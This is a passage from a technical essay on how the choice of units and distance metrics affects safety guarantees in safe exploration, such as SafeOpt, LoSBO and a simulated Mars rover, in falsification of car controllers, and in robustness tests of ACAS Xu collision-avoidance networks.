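In their conclusion, Plaut and colleagues list the algorithm's reliance on "perfectly computing distances between states" as a limitation. They compare this ability to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those seen before, and note that building one is still a major open problem. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

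This admission undermines much of the defence. Detectors usually output a score, and people judge them by how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change that separation, but the agent compares the score with a fixed ε, so it would ask for help far more often. The proof requires the actual values of the distances, not just their order, in the units of an encoding for which L is finite.

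Suppose the computed distance is always within a factor q of the true one. If it is too small by that factor, states up to q·ε away count as familiar, and a mistake can cause a loss of q·L·ε. If it is too large by that factor, the agent asks about states only ε/q apart, and the query term grows by a factor of qⁿ. A change of units has the same effects, and they leave the rates in T unchanged. A detector that occasionally reports a tiny distance for a completely new state is much worse, because no fixed q covers its errors. The loss from a mistake then has no limit below 1, as in the setting without local generalization, where one error can be fatal.

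### The baseline distribution

Coordinates also enter the theorems through an assumption about how states arise. When the policy class has finite VC dimension, Plaut and colleagues require that the next state is not too predictable. Given a baseline distribution β over states and a number σ between 0 and 1, they call a distribution p σ-smooth if p(X) ≤ β(X)/σ for every set of states X. With σ = 0.1, no set of states can be more than ten times as likely as it is under the baseline. The bound on mistakes R contains the term 1/σ, added to a term for the policy class. In the example with a million steps, the policy term is about 12, so the 1/σ term would be much larger if σ were 0.01, since it would equal 100.

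The earlier paper uses the uniform distribution as its baseline, and the later one calls it a common choice but allows any other. Changing units doesn't affect this baseline, since a uniform distribution over metres is also uniform over millimetres, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can. Suppose the machine's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 300 K and 400 K. Relative to a uniform baseline in temperature, σ = 1. If an engineer instead records inverse temperature and uses a uniform baseline in that coordinate, σ = 0.75, because temperatures near 400 K are 1.33 times as likely as under that baseline.

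That loss is small, but it can be much worse in other coordinates. Suppose a vehicle's speed is uniformly distributed between 0 and 20 m/s, and the engineer records kinetic energy, which is proportional to speed squared. The lowest 1% of the energy range covers speeds up to 2 m/s, or 10% of the states. The lowest 0.01% covers 1% of the states. The ratio of the share of states to the share of the range rises from 10 to 100 and keeps growing as energy approaches zero, so no positive σ works.

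The theorem then applies only under a stricter limit: the mentor's policies must have a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force by choosing the states one at a time, and it is infinite even for the class of single cut-offs. For states that are a single number, the earlier paper has a separate algorithm that handles cut-offs without assuming smoothness, but it does not extend the algorithm to several coordinates.

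The engineer can avoid the loss by converting the baseline along with the states, so that it becomes the distribution of energies that uniform speeds produce. Every set of states then keeps its probability under both p and β, and σ stays at 1. The baseline has to be stated as a fact about the machine, such as "all speeds are equally likely", because "uniform" means something different in each set of coordinates. The choice of baseline affects the running agent as well as the proof. The default learner in the worked-out example votes over a finite set of policies, which the builder chooses so that every policy in the class differs from some member of the set on at most a fraction 1/T of the states, measured by β.

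## A rover on mapped terrain and a machine with mixed settings

An agent without a mentor can enlarge its certified region by testing points near the region's edge. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that works this way. It searches for a machine's best setting under the constraint that every setting it tries is safe. One of its first applications was therapeutic spinal cord stimulation, where a bad setting hurts the patient.

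### Testing outward from a safe setting

SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted safety value and a standard deviation for every setting. Subtracting β standard deviations from the prediction gives a lower bound b(x), and a suitable β makes it very likely that the true value lies above the bound everywhere. If h is the safety limit, a new setting x′ joins the certified region when some certified setting x satisfies

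b(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This is again the ball of radius m/L, with the margin m calculated from the lower bound. SafeOpt then considers the certified settings that might be the best or might enlarge the region, and tests the one whose value is most uncertain.

In one example, a dial runs from 0 to 10, with h = 0 and a true safety value of f(x) = 0.25·(7 − x), so settings above 7 are unsafe. The engineer doesn't know f, but knows that it changes by at most L = 0.5 per unit of the dial. The lower bound at a tested setting is assumed to be always 0.05 below the true value. A test at 2 gives b = 1.2, which certifies everything up to 2 + 1.2/0.5 = 4.4. A test at 4.4 gives b = 0.6 and extends the region to 5.6. Tests at 5.6 and 6.2 extend it to 6.5. Each test halves the remaining distance to 6.8, where the lower bound reaches zero, so the region never includes an unsafe setting.

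The true slope is 0.25, so L = 0.5 is twice as large as necessary. With L = 1, reaching 6.5 takes ten tests instead of four. With L = 0.2, which is too small, the first test certifies settings up to 8, and the machine may move directly to an unsafe setting.

### A rover on Mars

A rover has to drive from one test to the next and may get stuck on the way, whereas a dial can jump straight to a new setting. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extended SafeOpt to this situation in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. They simulated a rover on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, using elevation models from the HiRISE camera with a resolution of one metre. Each square metre was one state, and the rover could move to any of the four neighbouring squares.

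The simulated rover resembles the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30° and travel 20 metres before an operator on Earth can send new instructions. Turchetta and colleagues set a more cautious limit of 25°, or a climb of tan 25° ≈ 0.47 m per one-metre step. Only climbs count as unsafe, so the rover may drive down a steep crater wall that it can't climb back up. The algorithm therefore lets the rover enter a square only if the step satisfies the slope limit, the rover can reach the square from the known region, and a path back exists through steps that satisfy the limit. The last two conditions depend on which squares connect to which and involve no distance.

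The test area had a hill in one corner and a crater in another. In 525 iterations the algorithm explored over 80% of the area that was safe to reach, without attempting an unsafe step. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version without the slope limit drove across the crater's edge and eventually attempted too steep a climb, as did a rover that moved at random. A fourth version followed both conditions but didn't seek out squares that would enlarge the region, so it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

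The distance in this problem needs no weights. Both map coordinates are lengths, and rotating the map doesn't change the terrain, so a metre north must count as much as a metre east. Slope is height divided by horizontal distance, both lengths, so its units cancel. A 25° slope rises 0.47 metres per metre, or 0.47 feet per foot.

Some numbers with units remain inside the Gaussian process. Its kernel, which gives the correlation between the values at two points, has a length scale that sets how far apart the points can be before their values become nearly unrelated. Turchetta and colleagues used a length scale of 14.5 m and a standard deviation of 10 m for heights. With their kernel, these imply that the height difference over one metre has a standard deviation of about 0.89 m. Before the rover has measured anything, each step therefore has about a 30% chance of being too steep, so the rover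 can't certify a step without measuring first. If someone switched the map coordinates to kilometres but left the length scale at 14.5, the standard deviation of the height difference would fall to less than a millimetre per step. The rover would then certify every step on the map before measuring anything, including the steps up the crater wall.

The size of the grid squares matters too. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an earlier study of the same problem, smoothed the terrain and used 20 m squares. Over 20 m, a 5 m vertical ledge averages out to a 14° slope, well within the limit. One-metre squares reveal that ledge, but a 0.4 m vertical ledge still averages out to 22° and passes. Physics makes the distance independent of units, but someone has to choose the length over which to measure slope, and the right length depends on the rover's wheels.

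The experiment is also weaker evidence for the Lipschitz rule than it appears. Turchetta and colleagues prove that the algorithm is safe with high probability when β grows over time according to a formula and the Lipschitz rule determines the certified region. In the experiment, they held β constant and took the region directly from the Gaussian process, using L only to choose which squares to visit. They also write that they had to tune the kernel's parameters to get both safety and good exploration. A rover on unfamiliar ground could not safely do this tuning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) later used almost the same values, a length scale of 15 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, on a smaller piece of Martian terrain.

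### When the agent doesn't know where an action leads

Turchetta and colleagues assume that the rover knows which square each move leads to. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. Their agent starts with a set of safe states and a record of past moves. A new state is safe if some action is certain to take the agent from it to a known safe state.

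The certainty comes from two Lipschitz constants, L_s for states and L_a for actions. If action a′ led from state s′ to s″, then action a in state s leads to a state within L_s·d(s, s′) + L_a·d(a, a′) of s″. Each recorded move therefore gives a ball around its recorded outcome, and the new action's outcome lies where all the balls overlap. The guarantee is deterministic as long as the constants are large enough.

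In one of their simulations, a robot jumps along a line that is dry within three metres of the centre and increasingly muddy beyond that. (The simulation has no units, so metres are assumed here.) L_s is 3. Suppose the robot has jumped from 3 to 0, the centre. The same jump from 4 must land within 3·(4 − 3) = 3 metres of 0, which is dry ground, so position 4 is safe. The jump actually lands at 1.5. From 4.1, the bound grows to 3.3 metres, which reaches past the dry ground, so the jump from 3 is not enough on its own to certify 4.1 as safe.

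On a line, L_s is a length divided by a length, so it has no unit. But Bıyık and colleagues motivate the method with a quadrotor drone, whose state combines three angles, angular and linear velocities, and a height. They note that Euclidean distance is the usual choice in practice and don't discuss weights. Both of their simulations have a one-dimensional state, so the results don't show how the method performs when one distance combines radians and metres.

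### Length scales as weights

A controller's settings often have different units. A steering controller might have a look-ahead distance in metres, which determines how far down the road it aims, and a filter delay in milliseconds. The theory does not specify how to combine them into a single distance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to robots with several safety limits, assumes only a Lipschitz constant "with respect to some norm".

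The kernel offers one way to combine them. A common kernel with a separate length scale ℓᵢ for each setting is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−½ · Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²/ℓᵢ²),

where s is the standard deviation of the safety value before any tests. The sum is a squared Euclidean distance in which each setting has the weight 1/ℓᵢ. Each difference has the same unit as its length scale, so the units cancel. With length scales of 5 m and 50 ms, a change of 5 m in look-ahead distance counts as much as a change of 50 ms in delay. Converting the delay to seconds leaves the model unchanged if the length scale becomes 0.05 s.

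If the length scale stays at 50, it now means 50 seconds, and a test at one delay appears to show whether every other delay is safe. Smaller errors in the length scale also matter. After one noise-free test, the standard deviation at distance d from the tested setting is s·√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). At a distance of one correct length scale, this is 0.80·s. If the model uses a length scale four times too long, the standard deviation at that distance is only 0.25·s, so the lower bound is too close to the prediction and the algorithm certifies settings on too little evidence. With a length scale a fifth of the correct one, the standard deviation there is practically s, so the algorithm is cautious but learns very little from each test.

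*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removes the Lipschitz constant L from SafeOpt and determines the certified region from the Gaussian process alone. The engineer no longer has to find L, but the length scales are then the only safeguard against extrapolating too far.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) gave SafeOpt a length scale four times too long, with everything else correct. The paper reports that the algorithm tried unsafe settings in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst test function. These figures can't both be right, because an average can't exceed the worst case, but both are around one run in ten. With a length scale a fifth of the correct one, the algorithm found worse settings than with the overlong one.

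### Failures with the right units

SafeOpt can also fail when the units and length scales are correct. Its safety proof requires a β that depends on the function's norm, which measures how large and how wiggly the function is relative to the kernel. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every existing implementation skipped calculating β from the norm and used a shortcut, usually a constant such as β = 2.

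To see whether the shortcut matters, they ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 random test functions with a norm of 10. For these functions, the correct β is always above 10. On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 tried an unsafe setting. When they calculated β properly, 1,338 runs tried an unsafe setting with the bound on the norm set to 2.5, and none did with the correct bound of 10.

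| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

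Final performance is the value the final setting achieves, scaled so that the safety limit is 0 and the best possible value is 1. Every run had a valid L and the correct length scale, so these failures come from wrong constants, not from a change of units.

Setting the norm bound high as a remedy can prevent runs from starting, and more than two thirds never started with a bound of 20, twice the correct value. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody currently knows how to derive a bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer may know how fast a steering error can grow, but has no similar intuition for the norm. The norm also depends on the kernel, so converting a setting to new units without converting its length scale changes the norm.

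### Safety from L alone

LoSBO, the method in the last row of the table, is their alternative. The name stands for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It keeps the Gaussian process for deciding which setting to try next, but certifies settings using only L and a bound E on the measurement error. If a test at x gives the measurement y, then x′ joins the certified region when

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

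The measurement y differs from f(x) by at most E, so f(x) ≥ y − E. By the definition of L, f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′). Therefore f(x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, so x′ is safe. The first setting is safe by assumption, and every later setting comes from the region that earlier tests certified, so every setting the algorithm tries is safe.

This guarantee is deterministic and holds for any choice of β and kernel, so an engineer can tune both while the machine is running. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will eventually explore everything it safely could, although it did well in the experiments. Safety now depends on L, E and the distance. In the comparison with SafeOpt, each function had a single input, so there were no relative weights to choose.

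*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests that L can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) also takes L to be known "in many cases". But *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) states that L is typically unknown and that worst-case values are so large that they prevent the certified region from growing. Each view is plausible for some machines. A rover's designer can use a map to bound how steep the ground is, while the effect of a filter delay on a car's path depends on the tyres, the speed and the other settings.

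L can be estimated from data, but Fiedler and colleagues warn against doing this where every test must be safe. Estimating L requires tests, and those tests must already be safe. Even without noise, the raw estimate can also be too small, because it is the steepest slope between any two tested points, which can equal L but never exceed it.

### Tuning a real car

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to several safety limits and used it to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a test track. The car drove at about 55 km/h on the straights. It had to stay within 2 m of its planned path and, after a simulated sideways disturbance of 1 m, keep its yaw rate (how fast it turns about its vertical axis) below 0.2 rad/s. Each limit has its own Lipschitz constant, so the outputs in metres and radians per second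 never share a scale.

The controller has three settings. Menn and colleagues rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and used one distance for all three, so L is the largest change in path error, or in yaw rate, per full range of a setting. In their simulations, L was 10 for path error and 3 for yaw rate, and E was 0.1 for both. Even a test with no path error certifies only (2 − 0.1)/10 = 19% of one setting's range, and a test with no yaw certifies only (0.2 − 0.1)/3 = 3.3%. A new setting must satisfy both limits, so the yaw rate determines how far the car can explore.

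For the car itself, they chose the constants from expert knowledge and simulation. They first tuned one setting over 15 tests, which improved performance by 70%, and then all three over 13 tests, which gained another 28%. The car never broke either limit, but the sample is small. Faults in data transmission also corrupted some of the measurements, so the bound E did not hold for them. The method tolerated those errors on that track, but the proof doesn't cover them.

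Dividing each setting by its range has the same risk as it did for the three-quantity machine described earlier, because a range need not reflect how dangerous a change is. Here, experts who knew the controller chose the ranges, so the ranges probably contain some information about sensitivity. The ranges also act as hidden units, so an engineer who doubles the range of one setting has to recalculate L.

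A single constant also has to cover the most sensitive combination of settings. For the path error, Menn and colleagues used L = 4 with one setting and L = 10 with three. This shrank the first setting's certified reach by a factor of 2.5, even if that setting had become no more dangerous.

### One sensitivity per setting

LoSBO's proof uses the distance only to bound how much f can change between two settings, so the sum of separate sensitivities from the three-quantity machine works as well. With a limit Lᵢ for each setting, the test becomes

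y − E − Σ Lᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≥ h,

and the rest of the proof stays the same.

For the steering controller, suppose the path error changes by at most 0.1 m per metre of look-ahead and 0.002 m per millisecond of delay, and a test leaves a margin of 0.2 m after subtracting E. Using these two limits separately allows a change of 2 m in look-ahead alone or 100 ms in delay alone. Using a single L with plain Euclidean distance allows 2 m or 2 ms if delay is measured in milliseconds, and 0.1 m or 100 ms if it is measured in seconds. The unit chosen for delay therefore determines which setting the algorithm can explore.

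Fiedler and colleagues trace the combination of a known L with bounded noise to system identification, which builds models of machines from recorded inputs and outputs. They credit Milanese and Novara with popularising it there in 2004. A separate sensitivity Lᵢ for each input suits this field because a model that predicts a machine's next output from past readings and control signals usually has inputs in several units. Each record (x, y) then confines f(x′) to the interval y ± (E + Σ Lᵢ·|xᵢ − xᵢ′|), and the true value lies where the intervals from all the records overlap. An engineer who can vary one input at a time in a simulation can look for each Lᵢ separately, but has to check the slope at many values of the other inputs.

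### One tolerance for every coordinate

Later work on safe exploration covers machines that learn their own dynamics while driving or flying, without being reset. In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove that such a machine can stay safe with high probability as it learns. They tested their method on a simulated racing car and a simulated drone, whose six state variables describe position, orientation and the corresponding velocities. They measure every distance in the infinity norm, which is the largest difference in any single coordinate. This norm avoids adding differences in unlike quantities, but it still compares their numerical values without regard to units.

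The theory also shrinks every limit by the same tolerance ε. With ε = 0.1, the drone has to stay 0.1 m inside its position limits, 0.1 radians (about 6°) inside its orientation limits and 0.1 m/s inside its speed limits. The theory doesn't ensure that these three margins are equally cautious.

Units have a much larger effect on predictions over several steps. If the learned dynamics are wrong by at most e at each step, the theory's bound on the gap between the planned and actual paths after n steps is e·(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). For a system with only a height and a vertical speed, and steps of 0.1 s, L = 1.1 in metres and metres per second. After ten steps the bound is about 16e, close to the largest possible gap of 14.5e. With height in millimetres, a speed of 1 m/s changes the height by 100 mm per step, so L = 101. The largest possible gap is then 4,510e, but the bound is about 10¹⁸e.

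The program that Prajapat and colleagues ran avoids this growth in its safety check by sampling possible dynamics from a Gaussian process and requiring each predicted path to stay within the limits. Its safety then depends on the kernel again, and the proof assumes a known bound on the function norm, which Fiedler and colleagues argue engineers can't supply.

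## Testing a car and an aircraft network whose signals have different units

Mixed units also cause problems when engineers search for failures in simulation. In a common method called falsification, a program keeps changing a simulated machine's inputs, such as a car's throttle and brake, until the machine breaks a safety requirement. The program needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. When the requirement involves both speed and engine revolutions, that measure depends on the units used for each.

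### From a requirement to a number

Engineers often write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. Its rules give each run a robustness number, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't. If the speed must stay below 120 km/h for 30 seconds, the number is the smallest value of 120 − speed during the run. A run with a top speed of 100 km/h gets 20, and one with a top speed of 115 km/h gets 5. Both runs are safe, but the second is closer to failing, so the program continues from that run's inputs.

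For combined requirements, the usual rules take the smaller of two numbers for "and" and the larger for "or". In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) give the example of a car whose speed must be above 20 km/h whenever its engine runs faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At every moment, either the engine must be at or below 4,000 rpm or the speed must be above 20 km/h. The number for one moment is therefore

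max(4,000 − rpm, speed − 20),

and the number for the run is the smallest of these over time.

At 3,000 rpm the engine term is 1,000. The speed term is −15 at 5 km/h and 80 at 100 km/h, but the maximum is 1,000 in both cases, so the program can't distinguish them even though the slower car is closer to failing. If the car's top speed is 120 km/h, the speed term never exceeds 100, so it has no effect on the maximum whenever the engine runs below 3,900 rpm.

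In revolutions per hour, the 4,000 rpm limit becomes 240,000 and the engine term at 3,000 rpm becomes 60,000. The engine term now hides the speed until the engine is within 100 revolutions per hour (less than 2 rpm) of the limit. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem.

Changing units never changes the sign of either term, so any violation the program finds is real. The units affect only whether it finds one. If it finds none, a violation may still exist.

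### Rescaling one signal

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues took 15 requirements and multiplied one output of the simulated machine by various powers of ten. They multiplied the limits in the requirements by the same factor, so every version described the same physical behaviour. They ran the established falsification tool Breach and their own method 30 times each on every version, and counted the runs that found a violation.

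The requirements fall into three groups of five. In one, the car must stay above a speed limit whenever it is in third gear. In another, the car's speed must stay below a limit between 133 and 137, and the engine must stay below 4,780 rpm. In the third, a fuel controller must keep the ratio of air to fuel close to a target while in its normal mode. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 150 for each group.

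| Requirement | Rescaled signal | Method | ×0.01 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above a limit in third gear | Speed | Breach | 150 | 101 | 77 | – | 99 |
| | | Bandit | 147 | 146 | 141 | – | 147 |
| Speed and engine both below limits | Speed | Breach | 148 | 56 | 2 | – | 1 |
| | | Bandit | 147 | 140 | 138 | – | 140 |
| Air–fuel error below a limit | Error | Breach | – | 72 | 83 | 26 | 24 |
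| | | Bandit | – | 82 | 89 | 85 | 75 |

For the second group, Breach's results range from almost always succeeding to almost never, although the car is the same in every column. The air–fuel error is a relative deviation, so it has no unit. Multiplying it by 100 just expresses it as a percentage, yet cuts Breach's successes from 72 to 26. Removing units therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a dimensionless number can still be large or small compared with the other term.

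Breach does far worse on the second group when both signals are brought to a similar size, which is an obvious remedy. Speeds are in the hundreds and engine revolutions in the thousands, so the relevant column is the one with speed multiplied by ten. There, Breach averages 0.4 successes in 30 runs, compared with 11.2 for the same five requirements without rescaling. Zhang and colleagues compare the 0.4 with 14.1, but that average includes three easier requirements.

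Breach fails when the scaling directs it toward a limit the car can't break. Suppose the speed limit is 135, the engine limit is 4,780 rpm, and the car is doing 100 at 4,700 rpm. Without rescaling, the terms are 35 for speed and 80 for the engine. Breach tries to reduce the smaller term, so it tries to make the car go faster. If speed is multiplied by ten, the speed term becomes 350, and Breach tries to make the engine run faster instead. The simulated engine never exceeds 4,780 rpm, so Breach uses its whole budget without finding a violation. If speed is multiplied by 0.01, the speed term is at most 1.35, which is almost always smaller than the engine term, and Breach succeeds in nearly every run.

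With the best scale for this group, the term that can fail thus almost completely masks the rest. Choosing that scale in advance would require already knowing which limit the car can break. The metric that makes any continuous function Lipschitz has the same defect.

The scale that ruins the search also improves the certificate that a safe run provides. Peltomäki and Porres (2025) state in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* that if a run's robustness is r, changing every signal by less than r cannot change whether the run meets the requirement. The certificate follows from this rule, which is a Lipschitz guarantee with L = 1, where distance is the largest difference in any one signal. At a constant speed of 100 and 4,000 rpm, the speed term is 35 and the engine term is 780. The robustness is the smaller of the two, so the certificate allows the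 speed to change by less than 35 and the engine by less than 35 rpm. Multiplying speed by ten raises the robustness to 350, and the certificate then allows the same change in the original speed but a change of less than 350 rpm in the engine.

### Choosing a term instead of a scale

The method of Zhang and colleagues treats the two terms as slot machines in a multi-armed bandit problem, where a gambler has to find out which machine pays best while playing. This avoids comparing the terms directly. In each round, the program chooses one term and tries to reduce only that one. It favors the term with the higher average reward so far, after adding a bonus for a term it has rarely tried.

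The reward is the amount by which the program has reduced a term, divided by the largest value of that term so far. If the engine term has fallen from 1,000 to 400 revolutions per minute, the reward is 0.6. In revolutions per hour, the term has fallen from 60,000 to 24,000, and the reward is still 0.6.

The car fails an "or" requirement only if both terms are negative at the same moment. The program therefore measures one term only at moments when the other is already negative. Units don't affect a term's sign, so they don't affect which moments these are.

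Across all 60 versions, the bandit method succeeded in 1,477 of 1,800 runs and Breach in 839. Scale hardly affects the bandit method's results, apart from a modest drop for the air–fuel error at the largest factor. But the method handles only requirements with two terms, and even at the original scale it missed the violation in almost half of its runs on the fuel controller.

### Dividing by the range

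Peltomäki and Porres instead divide the robustness number by its largest possible value. They train a neural network to predict how close an input will come to causing a failure, and such networks learn better from numbers of similar size. In their example, either the speed must stay below 50 for the first 10 seconds or the engine must exceed 2,700 rpm at some point in 30 seconds. Speed can range from 0 to 120 and the engine from 0 to 4,800 rpm.

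Suppose the car's top speed in the first 10 seconds is 5 and the engine reaches only 1,000 rpm. The terms are 45 and −1,700, so the robustness number is 45. The largest value either term can take is the engine's 2,100. Dividing 45 by 2,100 gives about 0.02, which makes the car seem close to failing although its speed is far below the limit.

Peltomäki and Porres therefore divide the number by the largest value of the term it came from, which they call the upper end of the term's effective range. For speed this value is 50, so the result is 45/50 = 0.9.

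However, their method still compares the terms in their original units before dividing, so one term can still hide the other. The scaled number can also jump when a different term becomes the larger one. In the earlier requirement, with the same ranges and the engine at 3,950 rpm, the engine term is 50 and its largest possible value is 4,000. At a speed of 69.9, the speed term is 49.9, so the engine term is larger and the scaled number is 50/4,000 = 0.0125. At a speed of 70.1, the speed term is 50.1 and its largest possible value is 100, so the scaled number is 0.501, about 40 times higher after a speed change of only 0.2.

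Another remedy is to let both terms contribute. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, rescale every signal to run from −1 to 1 and replace the minimum and maximum with averages. If both parts of an "and" requirement hold, with values of 0.1 and 0.4, the usual minimum is 0.1, while their formula gives √(1.1 × 1.4) − 1 ≈ 0.24. Raising the second value to 0.5 leaves the minimum at 0.1 but raises their result to 0.28. Their result has the same sign as the usual one, so a negative value still means a real violation. However, the ranges assumed for the rescaling now act as weights, as they did for the steering controller.

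These remedies have not replaced the usual rules. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the standard minimum and maximum on a car model with the same throttle, brake, speed, engine and gear signals.

### A radius without a unit

Dividing by the range also determines the meaning of a well-known test of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers originally stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, they trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

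Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), from 0 to 60,760 feet;
- the direction of the intruder, from −π to π radians;
- the heading of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own, from −π to π radians;
- the aircraft's own speed, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second; and
- the intruder's speed, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second.

The network advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports no conflict. Its output also depends on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each combination of these two has its own network, which makes 45 in total.

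In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced a program that can prove statements about such networks for every input in a continuous range. One property they tested is local robustness, which is unrelated to the robustness number of a car's run. A network is locally robust at a state if its advice stays the same as long as no input changes by more than δ. They tested one network at five arbitrary states, with δ from 0.01 to 0.1.

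Katz and colleagues give δ without a unit and don't say whether it applies to the physical inputs or to normalized inputs, which are measured as fractions of each input's range. Other numbers in the paper suggest that they worked with normalized inputs. One of their properties covers own speeds of at least 1,145 feet per second and intruder speeds of at most 60 feet per second. Each limit is exactly 45% of the input's range away from the midpoint, above it for own speed and below it for intruder speed. The same property has a minimum distance of 55,947.691 feet, which someone working in feet would be unlikely to choose. If δ applied to physical inputs, a value of 0.1 would allow the distance between two aircraft to change by only 0.1 feet, or about 3 cm.

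So δ is very probably a fraction of each range. If so, a δ of 0.1 allows changes of 6,076 feet in distance, 0.628 radians in each angle, 110 feet per second in own speed and 120 feet per second in intruder speed. These changes can all occur at once, each in either direction. The table converts the other values of δ to these units and gives the number of states at which the advice stayed the same.

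| δ | Distance (ft) | Each angle | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Robust states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,076 | 36° | 110 | 120 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.075 | 4,557 | 27° | 82.5 | 90 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.05 | 3,038 | 18° | 55 | 60 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.025 | 1,519 | 9° | 27.5 | 30 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.01 | 608 | 3.6° | 11 | 12 | 5 of 5 |

The full range of distances is ten nautical miles, so a δ of 0.1 is one nautical mile. Suppose an intruder is two nautical miles straight ahead. The states within δ = 0.1 include one with the intruder one nautical mile away and 36° to the left, and another with it three nautical miles away and 36° to the right. A pilot would not consider these states close, and the right responses may well be turns in opposite directions, so a network that changes its advice between them may be working correctly. Even δ = 0.01 covers a band of distances more than 1,200 feet wide,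 which matters far more when the intruder is 1,500 feet away than when it is 50,000 feet away.

No useful network can be locally robust everywhere. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019), in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network that was locally robust at every state would give the same answer to every input. In normalized units each range has length 1, so ten steps of 0.1 connect any two states, and if no step changes the advice, both states get the same advice. Katz and colleagues write that the acceptable δ has to be set separately for each state. Someone must then judge how much the encounter can change before different advice is appropriate, which is hard to do without converting δ into feet and degrees.

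Another condition allows the advice to change but limits how much the network's scores can change. Katz and colleagues define a global version, in which any two inputs within δ of each other must produce scores within ε of each other. This condition can hold for all inputs, and a network with Lipschitz constant L satisfies it with ε = L·δ. But checking it requires two copies of the network side by side, and they could do this only for small networks.

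### The range is a choice too

A fraction of the range stays the same when the units change from feet to metres, which is useful because publications use different units. For example, *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists the ACAS Xu inputs in metres and metres per second. But the same fraction represents a different physical amount if someone chooses a different range.

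*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) compares an open-source version of ACAS Xu with the official standards. The open-source version covers distances up to 56,000 feet, while the standard gives a surveillance range of up to 14 nautical miles, or about 85,000 feet. A δ of 0.1 would mean 5,600 feet for the open-source version and 8,500 feet for the standard, compared with 6,076 feet for the networks that Katz and colleagues tested. The open-source version also fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, so tests of it can't vary speed.

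Normalization also treats an angle like an ordinary number. Intruder headings of −π and π are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the range, so the normalized distance between them is 1, the maximum.

### Properties as regions

Most of the tests in *Reluplex* need no distance. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, each of which specifies a region of physical states and what the network must or must not advise there. One covers an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

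- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- direction within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead;
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is nearly opposite; and
- own speed of at least 980 and intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second.

In this region, the network must not report that there is no conflict. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tested.

If an engineer converts the distances to metres, the limits become 457 and 549, and the region contains the same encounters. The same is true for any reparameterization, including a nonlinear one such as using the inverse of the distance, as long as the engineer converts the limits too.

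A state's distance from the region depends on the units. Suppose encounter A is in the region except that the intruder is 1,900 feet away, 100 feet too far. Encounter B is in the region except that the intruder is 0.5 radians, or 29°, outside the permitted directions. If distance from the region means the largest difference in any input, then with lengths in feet it is 100 for A and 0.5 for B, so B seems two hundred times closer. In nautical miles, A's distance is 0.016 and B's is still 0.5, so A is closer. If each input is divided by its range, the distances are 0.0016 and 0.08, and A is again closer. Extending a proven property to states "near" the region therefore requires choosing the units or scaling first.

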